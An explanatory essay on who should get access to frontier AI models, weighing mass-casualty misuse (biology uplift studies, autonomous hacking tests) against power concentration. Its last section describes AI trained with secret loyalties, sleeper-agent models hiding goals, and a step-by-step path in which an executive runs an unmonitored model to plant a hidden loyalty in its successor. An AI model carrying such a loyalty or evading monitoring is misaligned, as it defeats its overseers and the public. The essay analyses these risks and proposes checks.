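# Access to the most capable AI during the transition: between widespread misuse and concentrated power

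## What is the transition period, and why is access to AI a dilemma in it?

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and people use them to write software, do scientific research and search computer networks for flaws. Some of these abilities could also help a person start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, or help a government or company free itself from the courts, voters and rivals that hold it in check. Decisions about who may use frontier models, and on what terms, therefore affect public safety and political order as well as business.

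Which AI systems count as "frontier" changes over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or compute, the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI.

The transition period is the time between the arrival of AI with catastrophic potential and a state in which people have durably contained its dangers. It has no agreed start date, but one candidate is April 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because of its skill at hacking. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), noted that some people doubted the danger, but that the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about it. The end is harder to define. At a minimum, a malicious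 person should no longer be able to kill large numbers of people with the best AI they can get, and those who control the strongest AI should remain accountable to someone. Both conditions would have to keep holding as stronger models arrive. Some writers would also use part of the transition as a reflection period, in which people put off irreversible decisions while they work out what future they want.

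Two failures could happen before then, which Dario Amodei calls "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In the first, a few of a model's many users cause mass death. In the second, a small group uses AI that nobody else has to gain power outside any accepted procedure, and nobody can take that power back. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists AI companies, including his own, among the possible culprits for the second. Its worst outcome is lock-in, a state in which a set of rulers, rules or values can no longer be changed. Letting fewer people use the model is the obvious protection against destruction, but it is also how a small group would gain sole access.

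### From a company's server to a public download

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Most people use AI models by sending requests to a company's servers, without access to the models' weights. This lets the company watch for abuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. As Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out, the company can also hide a model's flaws from the public, raise prices or cut users off.

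An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can examine it, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to an outside firm. But such releases are irreversible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer also cannot monitor what people do with them or stop them from removing the safeguards.

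Many other arrangements fall between these. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from full public download, through hosted and gated access, to models that only a few developers know exist. Graded access means giving users different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need the capabilities for. A trusted partner is an organisation approved to use a model, or a less restricted version of it, before or instead of the public.

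Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model that outsiders cannot, is the most closed form of access. It attracts little notice because there is no product to review, yet the most capable AI may now be used this way. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Standard's summary of the report, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, some of them are far more capable than anything on sale, and staff are discussing whether to restrict access to them. A developer that keeps its best model internal can still use it, and is then the only one who can.

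### The vulnerable world

The case for restricting access rests on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made before today's models existed. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) mentions AI only in passing. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than wise policy.

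Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the method themselves, and a ban on the materials would fail because they are everywhere. Deterrence would work on most people, but any large population includes some who would destroy a city no matter what happened to them. Even a very small number of these people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

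A technology doesn't have to be that simple to count. In another of his cases, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a biological agent, but a single release can kill billions. This is closer to what people fear from AI, because a model would only have to make an extreme act moderately easy.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over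 a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Even if it were true, ending all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would achieve little. Bostrom reckons that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person would be enough to use many of the conceivable weapons. Slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up protective research is worth attempting, but it would only delay the danger. The remaining response is preventive policing strong enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an attack, together with global governance strong enough to make every state carry it out. Bostrom imagines every citizen wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software monitors in real time. He estimates that this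 would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism". A system built to find terrorists can also be used to find dissidents, and a world government controlled by a pernicious movement might never permit an alternative. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone sees the data. He doesn't judge whether the protection is worth the danger, and he says his paper leaves out most of the case against these measures. He adds that such a system would take years to build, while a catastrophe might come with only days of warning, so a society that waits for proof may act too late.

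A company can withhold a frontier AI model as long as the weights stay on its servers, whereas nobody could withhold the glass needed for easy nukes. Watching what people ask of one model is also a far milder measure than watching everything they do. These differences make access restrictions attractive. Restrictions also create an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which others can build defences. But whoever guards the servers acquires some of the power that Bostrom worried a world government would have.

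His terms also help define when the transition ends. A vulnerability "closes" when protective technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. The world is "stabilized" when institutions keep a vulnerability that is still open from leading to catastrophe. Either would be enough to address the danger of destruction. But stabilization lasts only as long as the institutions do, and if those institutions are tyrannical, the transition has ended in the other failure, concentrated power.

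### Control against distribution

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, places policy responses to this tension on an axis from control to distribution. A step along it that lowers one risk can raise another. Fear of terrorists or runaway AI leads towards control, which includes restricting frontier models to governments and trusted parties, limiting open weights, and keeping research secret. Fear of concentrated power leads towards distribution, which for him includes both wide access and openness about how governments and AI companies use the models themselves.

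He illustrates this with a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release, so the best AI serves only the companies' own research and national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other's hidden progress, until one believes it has a brief lead and is tempted to strike first. This also fits one of Bostrom's categories, "safe first strike", in which a few powerful states have strong incentives to do enormous harm. Cutting the number of users from millions to two governments does not reduce that danger and may increase it.

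Conversely, wide distribution can lead to more concentration. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a company publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards meant to resist tampering, but outsiders remove them within months. A wave of automated hacking follows, governments ban the open publication of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from the companies that kept their models closed. Both stories are invented and show only that the mechanism is possible, not that it is likely.

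Barak leans towards distribution. He wants restrictions narrowly tailored to specific, measurable risks, and he treats a model's refusal to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to "buy time" for better defences, since open models keep improving. He also regards internal and national-security uses as the riskiest. He argues that if a model is reliable enough to train its successor, its maker should be able to build safeguards good enough for the public. That inference is weaker than its premise, because a company can supervise a few thousand employees in ways it cannot supervise a hundred million users, some of whom will try to break the safeguards. Barak grants the difference but replies that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed settings. He may well be right, but that is a reason to inspect internal use more closely, and it does not show that public release is safe.

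The trade-off between widespread misuse and concentrated power is also not fixed, because some measures help regardless of who has access to the models. Examples are better defences against disease and reliable methods for making AI follow instructions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats concentrated power as a crucial factor in the risk of catastrophic misuse, which would mean that tighter control does not always reduce even the risk it is meant to address. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can contest the decisions of those in charge.

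### An illustration with invented figures

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of users seems to matter so much. All the probabilities in this illustration are invented. Suppose that each user of a model has, independently of all the others, a chance p of 1 in 10 million per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that one given user does not is 1 − p. The chance that none of n users does is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

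1 − (1 − p)^n

This probability is about 0.01% with 1,000 users, 50% with roughly 7 million, and 99.995% with 100 million.

John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a society survives once many of its members can destroy it. The median survival time in years is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of people with that ability and the yearly probability that each one uses it. With the figures above, that is about 25 days for 100 million users and 7,000 years for 1,000. For a rough idea of how many people might have the skill, Sotos counted those who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000, though he notes that far fewer were actually engineering organisms. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gave each of the 180,000 a one-in-a-million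 yearly chance of making a civilisation-ending plague and got a median of 3.8 years. With 2,755 such actors, the median was 251 years. These results all depend on the yearly probability, which nobody has measured.

The formula also leaves out most of what an access policy could change.

Some users are more dangerous than others. Suppose that nearly all of the 100 million are harmless, but 10,000 of them have a chance of 1 in 1,000 each. The total risk is the same, but a provider that could identify and exclude those 10,000 would remove all of it and keep almost every customer. Cutting the user base to a random 1 million would still leave a yearly risk of nearly 10%. Who the users are can therefore matter more than their number, and it matters in small groups too. Sotos notes that a single capable person who is certain to act makes all the other figures irrelevant.

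The near-certainty of catastrophe with 100 million users assumes that p is known, and nobody knows it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model cannot help anyone cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it gives every user a 1 in 1 million chance per year of causing one. The average is still 1 in 10 million, but the risk with 100 million users drops from 99.995% to about 10%, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the model is dangerous and there is only a 10% chance that it is. With 1,000 users, the risk barely changes.

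Safeguards lower p. If they stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk from 100 million users would fall to about 1%. Only the model's uplift counts against it, meaning how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the resources they already had. Defences such as vaccines, early detection and clean indoor air reduce the damage from an attack, and could turn a would-be catastrophe into a local outbreak if they are in place beforehand.

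The formula's most serious omission is that it counts the 1,000 remaining users only as possible terrorists, when they may also abuse their exclusive access. If there were a 1% chance per year that they used it to seize power, that risk would be a hundred times the remaining risk of terrorist misuse. The two harms are different, and no formula can determine how many deaths would be as bad as a dictatorship. But a comparison that counts only terrorists will always favour giving access to the smallest possible group.

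### Four questions that people run together

Much of the argument about "access" mixes up four separate matters.

One question is who may use a model. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to design poisons. A designated laboratory could operate the tool while everyone had access to the medicines, so its benefits can reach many more people than use it.

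A company can let hundreds of millions of people use a model and remain the only holder of its weights. It can also lose sole possession against its will. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and a week later a copy was on the open internet.

Another question is who may build a stronger model. A rule that keeps a model from the public but lets its developer use it to build the next one may reduce terrorism but also widen the developer's lead. Limits on building need verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Barak warns that verification could be hard because a developer might disguise training as ordinary use.

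Finally, it matters who makes these decisions. The same restriction on a model leaves power with the public if the public votes for it, and with the company if the company imposes it on its own authority. Ball rejects both a hands-off approach and a general licensing body, the latter partly because it would put too much power over a basic technology in one place.

In July 2026, one open letter called for wider adoption of open-weight models, and another asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the first by early August. Employees of frontier AI companies organised the second, which drew over 1,300 signatures. Both letters could succeed, even though they seem opposed, because the first concerns who holds the weights of models already in circulation and the second concerns who may build stronger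 ones, and how fast. Truthout expects the result to be a two-tier arrangement, with AI everywhere in daily life and the ownership and governance of the most powerful systems still in a few hands.

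## How much could wide access add to the risk of mass-casualty attacks?

The illustration above relied on an invented number for the yearly chance that any one user causes a catastrophe. Researchers have measured only some of the factors that affect this chance, mainly how much AI helps people with little training do difficult biology and how well AI can break into computer networks by itself.

Engineered pandemics are the central worry because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, whereas the harm from a bomb or a nerve agent depends on how much of it someone can make and deliver. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts it with the Black Death as a model of a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons could kill as many, but advice can't replace the fissile material or the plants that make it.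 A biology laboratory costs far less, and most people are held back from making a dangerous pathogen, more than from making a nuclear weapon, by a lack of knowledge, which AI might provide.

### What held Aum Shinrikyo back

The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had plenty of money, its own laboratories, some trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale. In the early 1990s it tried and failed to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. Its members grew a nearly harmless vaccine strain of anthrax and could not tell useful strains of the botulinum bacterium from useless ones. They had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The sarin was impure, and a purer batch would probably have killed many more.

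The cult lacked some knowledge that exists in writing, and a language model can supply much of it. The cult also lacked the judgement to see that its work was failing and to find out why. A model can help with this too, if the user describes or photographs the problem well enough. Manual skill is harder to teach in words. For example, scientists usually learn to keep cells alive for weeks without contaminating them by working beside someone who already can. A model also cannot supply materials or equipment, though it might help someone plan how to get them.

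Aum is a weaker precedent than its frequent mention in this debate suggests. Anthrax and botulinum poisoning almost never spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would not have started a pandemic. It is also unclear whether better information would have saved the project. The group had scientists, money and several years. It may have failed because it lacked a few facts, or secrecy, haste and bad management might have ruined the project anyway, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

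### From the examination to the bench

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in 2025, poses practical problems that arise when virology experiments go wrong, some with images. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Such tests usually offer 4 to 10 statements per question, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time at best. Expert virologists average 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best reasoning model of the time did better than 94% of the experts, even within their own specialities.

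Newer models score well above the human average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a score of 58% for that model, compared with 59% for the slightly older Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5, which is also slightly older. These scores are so close that the test is probably no longer much help in judging which of the three would be most dangerous.

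A VCT score measures how well a model answers questions, but not whether a person can use the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with computer-based tasks. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. They worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the hardest of which allowed up to 13 hours, either with the internet alone or with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as well. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been scored on four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. This may overstate the novices' ability, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

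The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, despite the safeguards of mid-2025.

Models of the same generation helped people much less with hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial so far of AI help in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training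 and a short course on using AI, but had no protocols and no teacher. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference well within chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate than the group without AI at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an analysis added after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made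 success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling.

The gap between test scores and lab results exists partly because an expert has already written each test question and knows which details matter. A beginner in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge the reply. In the task that required the most design, the models often gave wrong answers that participants had little means of catching. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, plausibly because technique is easier to show than to describe. Some automated tests may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to retire a DNA-design test because it doubts that a high score means the design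 would work in a living cell.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from using AI in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish the core sequence. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The models in the trial are also old. The newest, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last week and is now 16 months old. Medical research has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The most rigorous evidence is therefore also the most out of date, and this will probably remain true in biosecurity, because growing cells takes as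 long as it always has.

Other features of the trial make a real attack look easier than it is. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The result is best read as a measurement from mid-2025, when eight weeks with unfiltered frontier models did not give novices the skills of a virologist.

### What the developers have found

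For later models, the main evidence comes from the companies that make them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model gave notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

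Anthropic described those protections as precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. OpenAI made a similar decision in *ChatGPT agent*, where it put a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf in the "High" category for biological risk while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. Such decisions mean that a company could not show its model was safe, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that the model is dangerous.

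Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly out of caution, and judges that it has not reached CB-2.

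That judgement rests on several exercises with people. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

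In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours on how to protect crops against an engineered plant disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

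The same document records serious weaknesses in the model. Its plans tended to be optimistic, and some of its numbers were guesses or wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these mistakes more often, while others carried them into the next step. This fits what happened to the novices in the laboratory trial. It also suggests that current models most help people with some training, who can recognise a bad answer but lack a particular speciality. There are far fewer of these people than chatbot users, and a policy aimed only at complete amateurs would miss them.

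Findings pointed to greater risk as 2026 went on. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* went further, saying the company's assessments indicated that Fable 5, the version for general use, could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

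*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes at length some of the findings on Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. Anthropic again placed it below CB-2.

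Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 findings, recommends new tests, larger exercises with people, and independent evaluation. Both criticisms are fair. The exercises involve only a handful of teams, and a participant's belief that a task would have been impossible alone can't replace a control group. The developer also interprets its own evidence, and it has a commercial reason to find its product safe enough to sell and perhaps some reason to describe it as powerful.

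It is also hard to infer the effect of wide access from these findings, because most of the exercises used a version without safeguards, which the public does not get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The measured uplift is therefore what a user could gain if the safeguards failed, or if somebody released an equally capable open-weight model. With the safeguards in place, Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

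### Breaking into computer networks

Hacking is easier to measure than biology because a tester can build a network, tell the model to break in, and see whether it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported such a test in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attack and defence. This one imitated a company with hardened systems, and the institute had not deliberately planted any way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run that they completed, and did original security research in the process. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until that April.

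Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The lack of defenders probably matters most when judging how a well-run bank would fare, and least for a small hospital with nobody watching its systems at night. Because of the extra access, it is uncertain whether the models would have got in from outside. Because the safeguards were off, the result shows what a developer, a favoured government agency or a thief with the weights could do with the models, but not what an ordinary subscriber could do.

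OpenAI (2026) had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level, and still released it widely. Before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. The institute thinks its own results support the rating.

These findings establish a dangerous capability more firmly than anything in the biological evidence, but more would have to happen for that capability to cause mass deaths. Taking over a company's network does not in itself kill anyone. An attacker would have to disable something people's lives depend on, such as hospitals, electricity or water, and keep it disabled for longer than people could manage with workarounds. The institute's experiment did not test whether this could be done.

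The same skill also helps defenders, which knowledge of how to make a pathogen mostly does not. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws that were already public. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says each round of work with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An attacker's AI can no longer use a flaw once the company has repaired it and customers have installed the repair, which can happen faster than people can gain immunity to a pathogen.

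### Are materials and intent the real limits?

Many critics think these tests of knowledge don't measure the main obstacles to an attack. Dangerous pathogens are hard to obtain, laboratories cost money and attract attention, and very few people want to kill at random. Most violent groups have political aims, and a pandemic that also killed their own supporters would not serve those aims. If these are the true limits, an AI that gives excellent advice adds little to the risk.

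The laboratory trial is partial evidence against this. Its participants had the materials, equipment and time, but about 94% of them still failed, which suggests that skill is a separate barrier for most people. The trial also partly supports the critics, because mid-2025 AI hardly lowered that barrier.

A second reply is that barriers multiply. Let a be the chance that a determined attacker obtains the materials and a place to work, s the chance that they then complete the laboratory work, and r the chance that a release does what they intend. If each stage depends on the one before, the chance of overall success is:

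a × s × r

Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 5%, s is 5% and r is 20%. The attacker then succeeds one time in 2,000. If AI multiplies s by 1.4, the trial's best estimate, that becomes about one in 1,400. If a later model raised s to 50%, it would become one in 200. Scarce materials keep all these figures low, but AI multiplies the risk by the same factor whether materials are scarce or plentiful. Physical controls, such as screening by companies that synthesise DNA, would offset even the larger increase if they made materials ten times harder to get.

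The critics' best answer is that the stages are not independent. People who can get into a well-equipped laboratory have mostly learned to work in one, so their s may already be high, and the people AI could teach the most tend to have no laboratory. The added risk then depends on how many people have the means but lack some essential part of the skill. The exercise on crop disease suggests that such people exist, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. In that exercise, generalists with a good model came close to specialists, though the task was planning and the generalists already had doctorates.

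AI could lead more people to attempt attacks without making anyone more murderous. Some people who would like to cause mass death presumably never try because they don't know how to begin, and AI that patiently guided them through the steps could lead them to try. Aum Shinrikyo shows that a well-resourced group with such aims can exist, but it is nearly the only clear example in modern times. That rarity is the strongest reason to think the yearly risk remains small. Even a small risk can mean an enormous expected loss, however, when a single successful attack might kill tens of millions of people.

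The objection is weaker against restrictions on hacking, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and some money, and criminals have plenty of motive. But most of them want ransom payments rather than deaths, which is another reason to expect serious economic damage from hacking well before mass casualties.

### Which capabilities to restrict

In biology, the case for restriction is strongest for sustained, expert-level help with making, altering or spreading dangerous pathogens. The uplift measured in lab work is modest and the measurements are old, so the case depends on the newest expert exercises and on how much harm a single mistake could do. Help with planning a whole project and finding out why an experiment failed matters most. Isolated facts matter less, and many are already in textbooks. Chemical weapons deserve similar treatment, though the evidence is weaker. The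 experts disagreed sharply about how much the model helped, and a chemical attack cannot spread by itself.

Nothing in these studies justifies keeping ordinary biology from the public. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards in August, it let the model answer health and education questions and interpret laboratory results again, but kept blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. The evidence roughly supports this division, although the blocks also affect drug developers. AI gave novices the clearest help with growing cells, but students and medical researchers do this every day, so blocking advice on it would hinder a lot of legitimate work and stop very few attackers.

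Developers have good reason to limit a model's ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack and to run an intrusion from start to finish without supervision. But owners have to find flaws in their source code before anyone can repair them, and Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search for them. Writing, translation, mathematics and most programming are even further from the dangers in these tests. A developer that withholds an entire model from the public because of its biology or hacking abilities must therefore also argue that its safeguards cannot separate the dangerous uses from the rest.

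## How could exclusive access become illegitimate power?

Restricting a dangerous model to its developer, and perhaps its government, gives those few users help with strategy, hacking and weapons design that nobody else can match.

Power is illegitimate when someone takes or keeps it outside lawful process and courts, voters or rivals can no longer correct it. Ordinary market strength can still be corrected. A company with the best model and most of the customers may overcharge them, but they can leave when a competitor catches up, and a court can fine the company or break it up. The company's power becomes illegitimate if, for example, it defies the court and nobody can enforce the order.

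A company could come close to holding illegitimate power without breaking any law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a firm with a near monopoly on advanced AI that expands across industry until it could quickly convert its factories to make weapons. In the United States, a monopoly is legal if the firm does nothing anticompetitive. Antitrust cases and new laws often take years, and a chief executive can use that time to hide the firm's size behind subsidiaries and lobby against intervention. An elected leader can also weaken courts and opponents through individually legal steps. In such cases, whether anyone could still reverse the result matters more than whether every step was lawful.

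### Why coups have needed people

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the economy going, so a coup fails if enough of them refuse.

A coup can succeed with very few active plotters. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Such coups succeed when the rest of the armed forces stand aside because of confusion, inertia or fear of bloodshed. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

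AI could remove this check by replacing the people. Davidson and colleagues describe AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots able to do a soldier's job. There could be many copies of it. By their estimate, the largest AI company might have enough chips by 2030 for 10^23 calculations per second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million (10^23 / 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 / 10^13) copies.

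A leader could have developers train AI to be openly loyal to him, so that it follows his orders even when they are illegal. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey him can sound like normal command. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. Without those operators, somebody has to decide when the AI should refuse an order, and generals may be reluctant to trust a weapon that can refuse. In a war, an army might deploy AI without operators before anyone had decided this.

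AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its official owner while working for someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them. For now the deception is basic, and planting it in a major product would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Davidson and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over AI research, because a chief executive could then have AI do the work without telling another human. A compromised model could also pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build.

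Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the AI has no improper loyalty. A few people would have far better help than anyone who might oppose them, whether they wanted to find gaps in a constitution, break into military networks or design weapons. Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse. For example, auditors using weaker AI might be unable to find a loyalty that an executive had planted with stronger AI.

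### One path, from first step to last

Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to plot a seizure of power. Amodei worries more about people misusing AI to seize power than to cause destruction. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest risk, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Companies have the chips, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious. That is a good reason to rank them below governments, although the ranking also suits Amodei's company, Anthropic, which supplies American defence and intelligence agencies.

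A company's leadership therefore has a longer path to power than a president does, with more points where someone could stop it. The version below combines steps that Davidson and colleagues describe.

1. The company keeps its best model internal, for safety reasons that may be sincere. Outsiders do not know how capable it is. A duty to disclose internal capabilities would alert the government and the public.
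2. AI takes over most of the company's research, and the company lets many of its researchers go. They can no longer refuse to take part or warn anyone. Giving employees on many teams the same access as executives would keep some witnesses in place.
3. The chief executive demands a version without safeguards or monitoring, perhaps on grounds of productivity. The company's security rules could prevent this if they bound executives as well as junior staff.
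4. The chief executive tells this model to train a secret loyalty into its successor. A rule that several people must approve any large training project could stop this, and an audit might find the loyalty afterwards.
5. The armed forces and their contractors buy the successor because it is the best available, and use it to design and run autonomous weapons. If they bought from several independent developers, one person could not control all the weapons.
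6. During a political crisis, the chief executive gives the order. Some weapons seize key sites and others fail to respond. By now the main obstacles are off-switches that work independently of the AI, forces still under human control, and public resistance.
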